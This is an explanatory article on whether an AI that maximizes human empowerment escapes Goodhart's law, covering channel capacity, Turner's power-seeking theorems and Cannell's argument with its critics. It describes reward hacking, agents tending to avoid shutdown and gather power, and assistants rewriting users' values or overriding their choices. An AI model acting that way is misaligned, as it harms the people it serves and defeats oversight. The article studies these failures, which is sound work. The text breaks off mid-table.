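# Whether maximizing human empowerment escapes Goodhart's law

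## What empowerment and Goodhart's law are

Human empowerment is a proposed objective for artificial intelligence. An AI that follows it tries to increase a person's ability to affect the world around her, without being told what she wants to do with that ability. Researchers at the University of Hertfordshire introduced the underlying measure in 2005 as a drive for animals and robots, and others later adapted it to machines that help people. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measurable stand-in for a goal to stop tracking the goal once someone optimizes the stand-in. Supporters argue that empowerment avoids a familiar failure of this kind because no one writes down a goal that could be wrong. Critics answer that the measure of empowerment is itself a stand-in.

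*AvE* (short for "assistance via empowerment"; Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) shows the appeal of empowerment with a small example. A robot operates four doors, and a person wants to go through door C. If the robot tries to infer her destination, it may guess B, open the wrong door and leave her stuck. A robot that makes no guess can instead work out which doors would let her reach more places, and open both B and C. Opening A or D as well would not give her anywhere new to go, because A is too small for her and D leads to the same place as C. An assistant is any AI system in the robot's position. The robot that makes no guess has a goal-agnostic objective, meaning one that neither states nor infers what the person currently wants.

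The approach is a response to reward misspecification, a difference between the objective that an AI receives and what its designers or users want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes it with two scores: the true value of an output, which nobody can observe directly, and the reward used in training, which developers build from human ratings, AI ratings or automatic checks. The reward is misspecified whenever it ranks outputs differently than their true value would. The training reward is a proxy, a measurable quantity optimized in place of the one that matters. Language models that learn from ratings can learn to pad their answers or agree with the user, because raters tend to like both.

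Recent models still show the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which adapts a set of simple simulated worlds for language models, leading models earned high visible reward while failing safety objectives that the visible reward left out. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants in practice, warns that optimizing for users' short-term satisfaction may produce behavior that weakens users in the long run. (It uses "empowerment" in the everyday sense, not the technical one.)

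Inferring the goal instead of stating it has its own difficulties. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) points out that people act against their own stated goals, sometimes do not know their goals, and change their minds. The real goal may also be missing from the assistant's list of candidates.

### Measuring control in bits

The technical measure comes from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable lines. Suppose a sender transmits a signal X and a receiver gets a signal Y. The entropy of Y, written H(Y), is the average uncertainty about Y in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing X reduces that uncertainty:

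I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains for somebody who already knows X. Mutual information depends partly on the line and partly on the sender's habits, since a sender who always transmits the same signal conveys nothing, however good the line. Channel capacity removes the habits. It is the highest mutual information that any way of choosing X could achieve:

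C = max I(X;Y), over all probability distributions for X

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, applied this to an agent acting in the world. The agent's actions are the signal sent, the environment is the line, and what the agent later perceives is the signal received. An agent's empowerment is the capacity of that channel. Its n-step empowerment is the most information that a sequence of n actions could carry into its sensors at the end of the sequence. The number n, called the horizon, sets how far into the future the effects of an action count. Later work on assistance usually replaces the sensor reading with the state of the world, so empowerment becomes the channel capacity between a person's possible actions and later states.

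Suppose a person has two buttons, and the left one always turns on a lamp while the right one always turns on a fan. If she presses each half the time, an onlooker who cannot see the buttons has one bit of uncertainty about the outcome, and learning which button she pressed removes all of it. No other pattern of pressing would let the onlooker learn more about the outcome from the button, so her empowerment is 1 bit.

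If we rewire the panel so that both buttons turn on the lamp, she still has two actions, but the outcome never varies, so H(Y) is zero and her empowerment is 0 bits. This is why we don't measure empowerment by simply counting actions, and why door D adds nothing once door C is open.

Finally, restore the original wiring but add a fault, so that each button produces the other's outcome 10% of the time. With even pressing, the outcome is still a coin toss to the onlooker, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Knowing the button no longer settles the matter, though. The remaining uncertainty is

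H(0.1) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits

which leaves an empowerment of about 0.53 bits. A one-in-ten fault destroys nearly half of the measured control. At a fault rate of 50% the buttons tell the onlooker nothing and empowerment falls to zero. At 100% it is back to a full bit, because a panel that always does the opposite of its labels is perfectly controllable by anyone who knows that it does.

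When actions are reliable, k distinguishable outcomes give log₂ k bits of empowerment. In the door example, if staying put counts as an outcome, opening B alone gives the person 1 bit, and opening B and C gives log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Opening all four doors still gives 1.58 bits.

Empowerment measures what an agent could do, and the pattern of actions that achieves the maximum is used only to calculate it. Salge and Polani (2017) observe in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* that an empowerment-maximizing agent may like to stand where it could jump off a cliff but never jump, because lying at the bottom would leave it with fewer options.

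The formula also doesn't rank outcomes by importance. A reliable choice between two shades of paint is worth 1 bit, and so is a reliable choice between staying in a country and leaving it. Klyubin and his co-authors acknowledged that if an animal living in total darkness can produce a flash that its eyes detect, selection for empowerment will preserve both the flash and the eyes, whether or not the ability is "useful" in the ordinary sense. Whether two outcomes count as different also depends on which effects are considered. Turning a page with the left hand or the right gives the same outcome if only the page is considered, but two outcomes if the feeling in the hands is included.

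### From a robot's own drive to a way of helping people

In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues wanted a single utility function that could guide any organism between the rare moments when evolution gives it direct feedback. They saw sugar around a bacterium, rank in a group of chimpanzees and money in a person's bank account as special cases of having more options. Their work was unrelated to assistance.

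Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment – An Introduction*, make the same point using the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even if they have no bottle to open and haven't worked through the ways their lives might go. The survey presents empowerment as a proxy for "preparedness", and preparedness as a proxy for an organism's future fitness. The description of empowerment as a proxy therefore came from its own developers rather than critics.

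To get a robot to help people, designers can change whose empowerment it maximizes. Salge and Polani distinguished three quantities a robot could try to keep high. Its own empowerment gives it a reason to stay in working order, and the human's empowerment gives it a reason to protect her and keep out of her way. The third, human-to-robot transfer empowerment, is the capacity of the channel from the human's actions to the robot's sensors, and it gives the robot a reason to stay responsive to her.

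In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a laser beam blocks a person's path but cannot hurt the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, so a robot that maximizes it would stand there, even without a programmed rule about lasers. This preference only becomes pronounced when the person is close enough to the beam to want to pass. Salge and Polani offered these heuristics as an operational counterpart to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, and said explicitly that the heuristics were not a complete account of ethical robot behavior.

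Du and colleagues then tested the idea with real users in a simulated spacecraft-landing game. As far as they knew, this was its first successful use with people. They also made much of the case for it as a "goal-agnostic" method. Their assistant's reward added an estimate of the human's empowerment to an ordinary reward for matters unrelated to her particular goal, such as avoiding collisions, so the designers still specified part of the reward.

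Channel capacity has an awkward property for an assistant that learns by watching. It depends on everything a person could do, while the assistant only sees what she does. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* therefore uses a different quantity, effective empowerment: the mutual information between the actions a person actually tends to take and later states, without maximizing over possible behavior. The full objective adds this up over time:

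E[ Σ γᵗ I(aₜ ; s⁺ | sₜ) ]

In this expression, aₜ is the person's action at time t, sₜ is the current state, and s⁺ is the state a random number of steps later, with longer delays less likely than shorter ones. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the average delay, which is ten steps at γ = 0.9.

The button example shows how far the two measures can differ. A person with a reliable lamp button and a reliable fan button has 1 bit of empowerment, whatever her habits are. If she presses the lamp button nine times in ten, her effective empowerment is about 0.47 bits. If she always wants the lamp, it is zero, even though she gets exactly what she wants every time. Adding a heater button that she never presses raises her empowerment to 1.58 bits but doesn't change her effective empowerment. This is part of the appeal of effective empowerment, because the assistant doesn't waste effort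 on options she has no use for. The drawback is that effective empowerment depends on how varied her behavior is as well as how much power she has.

Researchers have since applied the idea to language models. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a writing and coding assistant that completes only text a language model can easily predict, on the reasoning that such text involves little choice. The assistant leaves the important decisions to the person and does not try to infer what she is building. Heitzig and Potham (2026) are more ambitious in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, though they replace channel capacity with their own measure. Their working hypothesis is that a completely goal-agnostic objective could be enough to make AI systems both safe and useful.

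### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart remarked that a pattern found in past data tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." The usual modern paraphrase is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, say more exactly that optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to break down. How much this matters depends on optimization pressure, or how strongly a search selects for high values of the proxy. They distinguish four mechanisms, and Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, illustrates all four with basketball, where height is a fair proxy for ability.

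Regressional Goodhart occurs when the proxy equals the goal plus random error, because picking the highest proxy value also selects for a large error. A coach who selects players by height alone will get a team that is better than average but not as good as its height suggests. When the goal and the error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, half of the apparent advantage is real on average.

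Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimizing a proxy leads to unusual cases where its normal relationship to the goal no longer holds. For example, taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes on the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. For example, a boy might notice that good basketball players are tall and take up basketball to grow taller.

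In adversarial Goodhart, someone with a different goal exploits the proxy because they know it decides the outcome. For example, aspiring basketball professionals who learn that teams select for height may lie about theirs.

These mechanisms differ greatly in how much harm they do. Regressional Goodhart is unavoidable whenever the proxy differs from the goal, but it is the mildest, because the option with the highest proxy value is still the best bet if noise is the only problem. Extremal Goodhart can make the highest-scoring option worse than an average one. It can also appear without warning, since a proxy may seem reliable at every level of optimization tried so far. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) suggests that the mechanisms tend to appear in order as optimization becomes more powerful, with regressional effects first, then causal, extremal and adversarial ones. A proxy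 that has held up in the early stages may therefore still fail in the later ones.

No proxy escapes Goodhart's law in the strict sense, because some noise always remains. The debate worth having is whether a proxy can escape in a weaker sense, where the person keeps getting better off, or at least does not get worse off, as the assistant gets better at raising the proxy.

### From the assistant's estimate to what the person wants

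Anyone who claims that maximizing empowerment escapes Goodhart's law has to name the proxy and the goal, and there are several candidates for both. An assistant works with an estimate of empowerment, which is a proxy for the true channel capacity between a person's actions and later states. Channel capacity is a proxy for real control, which is the person's ability to deliberately bring about the outcomes she wants. Real control is in turn a proxy for what she wants. Goodhart's law can act at each of these links, and escaping it at one does not mean escaping it at the next. For instance, a proof that everybody wants more control would not make an assistant's estimate of that control more accurate.

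The estimate can be wrong because the assistant's model of the world is wrong. Salge and colleagues noted in their survey that an agent computes only an approximation of its empowerment, based on its model. The estimate can also be wrong because designers deliberately substitute a simpler measure. Computing channel capacity is so slow in realistic settings that Du and colleagues replaced it, in their user study, with the variance of the final states reached by randomly sampled actions. This substitute works if noise is weak and about the same everywhere, but otherwise it can mislead. For example, a gusty wind that throws a drone about gives its pilot a wider spread of final positions but less control.

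*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* estimates effective empowerment more directly, using two learned predictors of the future, only one of which is given the person's current action. The difference between their predictions indicates how much the action matters. Such predictors are reliable in situations like those they learned from, but an assistant that searches for high estimates has an incentive to leave those situations, which creates the conditions for extremal Goodhart. The paper also warns of reward hacking where an assistant can restrict the information in its own observations. To escape Goodhart's law at this link, the estimate would have to stay accurate in the states that the assistant seeks out because the estimate is high there.

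Even a perfect estimate of capacity would describe only the channel, and control also requires a person who can use it. The panel whose buttons always do the opposite of their labels has a capacity of 1 bit, but a newcomer who trusts the labels will get the wrong outcome every time. Heitzig and Potham object that channel capacity has no clear interpretation as a capability to attain goals, and that it ignores the limits of human rationality. Capacity also doesn't depend on what people want, so the flash in the dark adds to it even if nobody would ever want the flash. Maximizing empowerment would escape Goodhart's law here only if an assistant that pushed capacity very high did so by adding options that people can understand and use, rather than distinctions that mean nothing to them.

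Even real control may not be what a person wants. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that decides to have a child. An assistant devoted to keeping the parents' options open might discourage them, because they will have far fewer choices of where to go on holiday. People often give up control on purpose, by marrying, signing a contract or settling in one town. Leaving a person's goals out of the assistant's objective does not remove this conflict, because the assistant then pursues more control instead. Supporters reply that, over a long enough time horizon, control is useful for almost any goal a person might have.

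## The argument that every long-term goal leads to empowerment

The fullest version of this reply comes from Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. He builds on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate ones, such as staying alive, gathering resources and keeping options open. Writers on AI risk usually treat this as a warning, since an AI with almost any goal might then resist shutdown or compete with people for resources. Cannell accepts the warning but thinks convergence also helps anyone building an assistant. If people's goals also converge on power, an AI doesn't need a detailed model of what each person values, because more power will help her pursue whatever she values.

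In a separate discussion he called empowerment "about as immune to Goodharting as you can get." His reasoning has four steps:

1. Goodhart's law is a divergence between plans. As optimization gets stronger, the best plans for the proxy move away from the best plans for the true utility function (a rule that gives every possible future a number, with higher numbers for better futures).
2. As the planning horizon lengthens, the best plans for nearly all reasonable utility functions become alike.
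3. Empowerment measures what those plans converge on.
4. Empowerment is therefore the proxy whose best plans diverge least from those for a person's true utility function, even if nobody knows what that function is.

Cannell compares three imaginary AIs. One that maximizes a crude measure of happiness might fill the universe with smiling faces, or with people engineered to be docile and blissful. One that maximizes a company's share price might cause hyperinflation in the currency that defines the price. One that maximizes human empowerment would keep people alive, because dead people have no options, and would leave them better able to pursue goals that nobody wrote down. He expects all three to build up their own power first, and admits that this would make a helpful AI hard to tell from a selfish one at the start.

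He also thinks empowerment already explains much of what people value. Animals could not evolve to plan explicitly for offspring decades away, so they evolved drives for knowledge, status and play that roughly track empowerment. He names sexual attraction as the main exception, along with love and altruism. One commenter replied that a drive's origin doesn't settle what people want now, since people want to have fun and avoid suffering as ends in themselves.

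The convergence claim also has a mathematical form. Let wₜ be the state of the world at time t, V(wₜ) the value that a person places on it, and P(wₜ) a measure of her power in it. Let plan(…) stand for the best plan for whatever total is inside the brackets. Cannell's claim, with γ for the discount factor, is then:

as γ → 1, plan( Σ γᵗ P(wₜ) ) ≈ plan( Σ γᵗ V(wₜ) )

The discount factor γ sets how much the future counts. An outcome ten steps away has about 35% of the weight of an immediate one at γ = 0.9, and about 90% at γ = 0.99. The formula therefore describes very patient planners. Cannell says that it holds for a wide class of value functions and that convergence theorems support it.

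If the claim is right, a person's power is linked to what she wants, but the assistant's estimate of her power can still be wrong.

### What the theorems on power prove

The theorems closest to this claim come from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They study an agent that moves among a finite number of states, in a model called a Markov decision process. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that earns the largest discounted total. They define an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there on average, across many possible reward functions:

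POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

Here V*(s, γ) is the highest total reward the agent could earn starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front stops POWER from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A dead end then has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward, because the agent can't go anywhere else. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such rewards.

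The theorems concern what is true for "most" goals, which Turner and colleagues define by shuffling a reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way. A comparison holds for most goals if, for every starting reward function, it is true for at least as many of the shuffled versions as the opposite comparison is.

Suppose an agent must choose between a left-hand room and a right-hand room, and cannot come back. If the futures available on the right include a relabeled copy of every future available on the left, the right-hand room gives at least as much POWER for most goals. Going right is also optimal at least as often, if the agent has no other way into either room. A further theorem covers agents that care only about their long-run average reward (γ = 1). For most goals, these agents end up in the larger of two similar sets of long-run outcomes. Shutdown is a single state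 with no exits, so agents with most goals tend to avoid it.

These results apply only to optimal policies in finite, fully observable worlds that have the required symmetry. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) relaxes the optimality condition and shows that many other decision procedures also tend to seek power, as long as changing their settings can direct them toward different outcomes.

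The theorems support convergence, but a weaker kind than Cannell needs. The formula above equates agents' plans all the way to the end, while the theorems show only that agents with different goals tend to make the same choice at certain forks. A patient agent keeps its options open until it reaches the state it likes best and then stays there, and an agent with another goal settles in a different state.

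Even early in a plan, more power isn't always better. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one route leaves three places where the agent can stay within reach, and another leaves only two. The first route leads to more POWER (3/4 against 2/3), but when rewards are random, it is the best first move only a third of the time. The rest of the time, the other route reaches the best place more directly.

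POWER is also a different quantity from empowerment. Empowerment is a channel capacity computed over a chosen horizon, and the choice of horizon can change the result. Turner and colleagues describe a state whose empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even, so it does not converge as the horizon grows. They also compare two worlds that have equal empowerment at every horizon, even though only one of them lets the agent control both where it is midway and where it ends up. A theorem about POWER therefore does not automatically apply to an assistant that maximizes channel capacity.

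### From one's own options to someone else's

The theorems describe an agent preserving its own options, but an assistant has to look after another person's. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, extended the idea to another agent's options before Cannell did, and he cites their work as an early test. Their assistant tries to increase another agent's "choice", measured by the number or variety of states that agent can reach. They reason that more choice is useful for most goals, so giving an agent more choice will probably help it, though this isn't guaranteed for any particular goal.

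The step is sound when the assistant adds options without taking any away. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, represents an agent's power by the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each final outcome. If one situation offers every lottery that another does, plus others, an agent that maximizes expected utility can't do worse in it, whatever its goals are. Opening door C for the person in the earlier example helps them in this way. But Tarsney notes that most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others.

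When giving a person some options means withholding others, the right choice can depend on her goals. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and an assistant can give her one of two powers. A veto lets her rule out any one outcome and leaves even odds between the other two. A boost lets her raise the chance of any one outcome to 3/5, with 1/5 for each of the others. If she dreads one outcome and is equally happy with the other two, the veto is better, because the boost would leave at least a 1/5 chance of the outcome she dreads. If only one outcome is any good to her, the boost is better, because it gives her a 3/5 chance of getting it instead of 1/2.

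Tarsney uses a general version of this case to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power can correctly predict which one agents are likelier to choose, unless we know something about how their goals are distributed. Empowerment is a complete ranking because it gives every situation a number. The veto has about 0.58 bits of empowerment and the boost has 0.21 bits. An assistant that maximizes empowerment will therefore give everyone the veto, including people who would do better with the boost.

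Tarsney's results support Cannell's argument more when power is nearly absolute. Someone who can bring about any outcome with certainty can get whatever she wants, so no expected-utility maximizer would prefer a different position. A superhuman assistant serving a single person might give that person close to this much power. The argument is weaker when many people are involved, because people who want different things can't all have absolute power. Tarsney gives the exception of friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any of them could dictate the toppings.

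A different objection, from Thorstad's (2026) *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is that an agent acts on the values it has, so we can infer little about what it will do from what most rearrangements of those values would favor. Thorstad was criticizing predictions that AI will seek power, but the point applies at least as well to an assistant's client, whose goals aren't random and may be among the exceptions. He also points out that useful things aren't worth getting by any means whatever. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people.

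Thorstad's "Dreamland" example shows that the theorem's implications depend heavily on how we count states. The example replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as different stages of counting sheep, which the agent can move among freely but never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favor entering it. Thorstad suspects that a sophisticated agent would see these states as nearly the same and value them similarly, but then we can't infer much about shutdown by counting states either. An assistant that scored a person's options by counting the states she could reach would have a reason to move her into such a network.

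### Power that nobody spends

Power is useful because people can use it to get other things, and doing so often leaves them with less of it. Charlie Steiner objected in the comments on Cannell's essay that an AI that only wants him to be powerful opposes the things he wants to do with power, "because I might spend my power on them." Another commenter's examples were tourists who go deep underwater in a submarine and protesters who have themselves tied to a tree. The assistant in the spacecraft-landing game could show the same problem by hovering instead of landing.

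We can show the conflict exactly with a small example. A person stands at a junction with three rooms, and once she enters a room, she can't leave by herself. The assistant can leave her there or bring her back to the junction. We compute her empowerment one step ahead and add it up over time with a discount factor, as Franzmeyer and colleagues do with choice. Her empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, at the junction and 0 bits in a room, because nothing she does in a room changes where she will be.

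If the assistant leaves her in her room, it scores 1.58 bits once. If it brings her back after every visit, it scores 1.58 bits again and again, and she never keeps what she chose. Suppose that she loves one room and gets 1 unit of value for each step she spends in it, and nothing elsewhere. The totals are then:

| Discount factor | Empowerment if left in her room (bits) | Empowerment if always returned (bits) | Value to her if left in her room | Value to her if always returned |
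|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 2.11 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 1.58 | 8.34 | 9.00 | 4.74 |
| 0.99 | 1.58 | 79.6 | 99.0 | 49.7 |

At every discount factor γ, the plan that is best for her power differs from the plan that is best for her. As γ approaches 1, where the two plans should coincide, the assistant has more and more reason to keep fetching her, and her loss approaches half of everything she could have had.

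Computing empowerment further ahead doesn't solve the problem. If the assistant keeps bringing her back, she alternates between the junction and a room. For any fixed horizon, she can still choose which room she will be in at the end of it from one of those two positions. The assistant therefore scores 1.58 bits on every other step, which is more than it would score by leaving her alone when γ is close to 1.

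With random rewards and γ close to 1, her POWER at the junction is 3/4 if the assistant will leave her alone and 5/8 if it will keep fetching her, because she would then spend half her time at the junction. Maximizing POWER at this point correctly means leaving her alone. But once she has settled in her room, her POWER is only 1/2, and the assistant can raise it to 5/8 by bringing her back. An assistant that recalculates as it goes will therefore undo her choice to settle there, even though it was right to permit it.

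Cannell replies that much apparent spending converts one kind of empowerment into another. Money spent on an evening with friends builds social standing, and a submarine trip provides knowledge and a good story. He accepts that some cases are pure spending, such as an expensive meal eaten at home alone, and says that people with short horizons are then trading long-term power for immediate pleasure. His title says "almost" because he would have the AI learn people's short-term values separately and use empowerment only for the long term, which he considers the harder part to learn.

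The conversion reply works when a choice closes some options but leads to better ones later. A person who spends her savings on a medical degree has fewer choices this year but more in ten years, and a patient assistant would see that. The reply doesn't work for the three rooms, because the woman who wants to stay in her room would want the same thing at any discount factor. The conflict arises because she values a final state for its own sake. Learning her short-term values wouldn't help either, because where to live for good is a long-term question, which Cannell's division of labor leaves to empowerment.

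His solution also gives up some of the goal-agnosticism that made the approach attractive, because the assistant has to infer people's short-term values and can get them wrong. Cannell also suggests matching the AI's discount factor to the person's, but warns that taking this too far causes divergence.

### Whether empowerment washes other goals away

Steiner's deeper worry is that such an AI would change people's values. He compares gradual changes in a person's values to water running downhill. Some streams end in a nearby pond, but many rivers lead to the same ocean, and "Being in the ocean means forgetting where you started." An AI that maximized his power would have an incentive to persuade him, or rewrite him, to want power as an end in itself. Whether he began as an ordinary human, a sadist or a machine that values only paperclips, he would end up in the same place, with his original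 goals "all rinsed away by a convergent instrumental goal."

Cannell answers that the AI would have no incentive to change a person's long-term goals, because maximizing her empowerment is nearly the same as maximizing her ability to achieve them. The AI would also have to preserve her identity, or it would no longer be empowering the same person. It would also give her power over itself. And if it were more capable than any human, acquiring resources for her would be easier than turning her into someone better at acquiring them.

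Steiner was not persuaded by the point about identity. He argued that an AI searching for the most powerful future version of a person would treat her identity as a constraint and change everything that the constraint allowed. The AI might also leave her goals intact but stop them from having any effect.

The three-room example partly supports Cannell. Channel capacity depends on what a person could do, so changing what she wants doesn't raise her score at the junction. But the total over time also depends on where she actually goes. If the assistant cannot bring her back from a room, someone who likes to linger at the junction will score higher than someone who picks a room and settles down, so the assistant has a reason to make her like lingering. Another commenter compared an AI that spends Monday gathering resources to give someone on Tuesday with one that spends Monday brainwashing her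 to be more power-hungry. Both might raise her later power, and he could not see how the formula would rule out the second.

Cannell concedes part of this. He writes that optimizing only for empowerment may eventually "strip away some of our human values", though not most of them, and that an AI might alter people's minds once those minds became the limit on their power. He thinks such an AI would plausibly want people to upload themselves into computers and would plausibly reduce the biological population. He also accepts that his formula fails for a person who wants to die, but argues that a well-aligned AI would prevent suicide anyway.

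Cannell is less troubled by these results than his critics because he expects the values that depart from empowerment to be the most likely to fade anyway. The commenter with the Monday example replied that these values also determine what kind of future people get. Even if Cannell is right that people will stop caring about them, that isn't a reason for an assistant to speed up the change.

### Approximations that an AI could exploit

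Cannell's strongest claims are about empowerment itself, which he accepts real systems can only approximate. In the discussion where he called it nearly immune to Goodhart's law, he added that an approximation may be exploitable to some degree, depending on the details.

In one example from his essay, an AI measures the effect of a person's actions on what she perceives, so a mirror gives her a high score. Measuring the effect on the state of the world avoids this but leaves another problem. Some sequence of keystrokes would give any of us control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Nobody can work out what the sequence is, but a naive calculation of channel capacity treats the money as already ours because typing it is physically possible. Cannell suggests counting only the states that a person could realistically reach, which would require a model of her mind as well as of her surroundings.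 A commenter raised a related problem, in which a device scrambles a person's actions so that they determine everything but she can't use them to get what she wants.

Cannell does not think such flaws threaten his argument. He says a selfish AI would need a good estimate of its own empowerment, so any capable AI will have solved the problem, and a bad approximation would hold back selfish and helpful systems alike. But a selfish AI that believed it owned money it could not unlock would find out as soon as it tried to spend it. An assistant that made the same mistake about a person's money would keep receiving a high score while she remained poor, and nothing in its objective would correct the error.

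## The argument that empowerment guarantees average reward

Cannell's argument requires the best plans for most goals to resemble the best plans for gaining power. A more modest defense is that someone with high measured control must also be getting a certain amount of what she wants, even if those plans differ. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* presents a theorem of this kind. As far as its authors knew, it was the first formal link between maximizing empowerment and maximizing reward.

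### The theorem and its assumptions

For γ close enough to 1, which means a long enough horizon, the theorem is:

√E ≤ (β/e) × J

Here E is the person's effective empowerment, added up over time. J is the reward she earns, averaged over the goals she might have and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The number e is about 2.718, and β measures how reliably she picks better actions over worse ones. Rearranging shows that J is at least e√E/β. The proof measures information in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). At β = 5, an effective empowerment of 1 nat guarantees an average reward of at least 0.54.

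The theorem assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational, meaning she chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × the action's value to her). At β = 0 she acts at random. If one option is worth 1 and another is worth 0, she picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99% of the time at β = 5. She makes mistakes, but she is never more likely to pick a worse option than a better one. The newcomer who trusts a panel with reversed labels is more likely to pick the worse option, so the theorem doesn't apply to her.

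It also assumes that every goal she could have is equally likely, where a goal is a way of dividing a fixed amount of reward among all the states of the world. In the paper, this uniform distribution could represent uncertainty about one person's goals, the various tasks she might attempt, or a population of people who want different things.

The last assumption is that every state is reachable, so that given unlimited time she could get anywhere.

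The theorem doesn't specify how close to 1 γ has to be. The paper's own assistant normally used γ = 0.9, a horizon of about ten steps. The writing assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* relies on an estimate for a single action, so a result about long horizons doesn't support it.

### What a floor would do against Goodhart's law

A proved inequality holds in every situation that satisfies its assumptions, however strange the situation or however hard an assistant searched for it. So, unlike an observed correlation, it isn't vulnerable to extremal Goodhart. If 1 nat of effective empowerment guarantees a reward of 0.54, then a plan that scores 1 nat can't leave the person with zero reward.

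The guaranteed average reward also rises with the score. Since J can't exceed 1, E can't exceed (β/e)², which is about 3.4 nats at β = 5. An assistant that reached this limit would have to give her the highest possible average reward. The theorem would therefore preserve the link between effective empowerment and what people want, although an assistant could still misestimate effective empowerment.

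### How the proof works and where it is weak

The proof concerns what an observer can learn about the distant future from a person's present action. If she can always get from anywhere to anywhere else, the direct effect of one action eventually fades, but her goal lasts and shapes everything she does later. Over a long enough horizon, an action is therefore informative about the future only because it reveals her goal.

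The proof then limits how much an action can reveal about a person's goal. Someone who acts at random reveals nothing. When the values of her options lie between 0 and 1, a Boltzmann-rational choice can be at most (β/e)² nats more predictable than a random one. Finally, her choices depart from randomness only because some actions serve her goal better than others. The proof therefore replaces the fixed limit with one that depends on the reward she earns, which implies that informative actions must also be rewarding.

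Reachability isn't enough to make the effects of an action fade. Suppose she chooses once, with equal probability, between two rooms that she can never leave. She can reach both rooms from where she starts, but her choice determines where she will be forever, so her effective empowerment is 0.69 nats. At β = 1 the theorem would limit it to 0.14 nats, so the theorem can't cover permanent choices, such as settling in one of the three rooms in the earlier example.

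The final step of the proof also fails in a simple case. Suppose a person with β = 1 chooses between options worth 1 and 0, and an observer doesn't know which is which. She picks the better one 73% of the time, so her choice reveals about 0.11 nats about her preference. The proof's formula gives an upper bound of (0.73/e)², or 0.07 nats. The published argument therefore doesn't fully establish the theorem, even for people who meet its assumptions.

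*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) also supports the idea of a floor, but with a different argument. Three of its four authors had also worked on the 2024 theorem. The paper considers an agent with a set of skills, each a whole way of behaving. The agent finds out what its reward is and then picks the skill that earns the most. If every state's reward is an independent draw from the same bell curve, the agent's average reward is at least about half the mutual information, in nats, between its choice of skill and later states. The new bound needs neither Boltzmann rationality nor a γ close to 1, but it still treats all states alike.

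This floor is most informative when an agent has strong control over a few distinct outcomes, and it becomes less informative as the number of outcomes grows. If an agent can reliably reach either of two states, the floor is 43% of the average reward it actually earns. With a hundred such states, the floor is 9%. An assistant that keeps adding options therefore weakens the guarantee.

### The floor can rise while the reward falls

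A higher guaranteed minimum doesn't necessarily mean a higher average reward. At β = 5, increasing effective empowerment from 0.25 to 1 nat would raise the 2024 theorem's guarantee from 0.27 to 0.54, but the human's actual average reward could fall from 0.9 to 0.6 without violating the inequality.

Ji and colleagues give an example in which the starting point with more empowerment has a lower average reward. It offers a reliable choice between two outcomes, while the other starting point offers a less reliable choice among three. They describe their theorem as a bound and not a ranking.

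Heitzig and Potham proved a simpler lower bound while comparing their measure of power with channel capacity, and it makes it easy to put numbers on such a case. It applies to a fully rational person who makes a single choice and whose goal is always one particular outcome. Her empowerment in bits, C, can't exceed the base-2 logarithm of the sum of her best chances of reaching each outcome. If there are three outcomes and she is equally likely to want any of them, her average chance of success is therefore at least 2^C/3.

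Suppose the outcomes are A, B and C, and an assistant can arrange a person's situation in one of three ways. It can let her aim at any of the three with an 80% chance of success, where a miss is equally likely to produce either of the others. It can let her choose A or B and be certain to get it. Or it can guarantee A. The last two columns of the table are for people who want one outcome 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time.

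| What she can get | Empowerment (bits) | Guaranteed success, even goals | Actual success, even goals | Actual success, mostly wants A | Actual success, mostly wants C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B or C, at 80% | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
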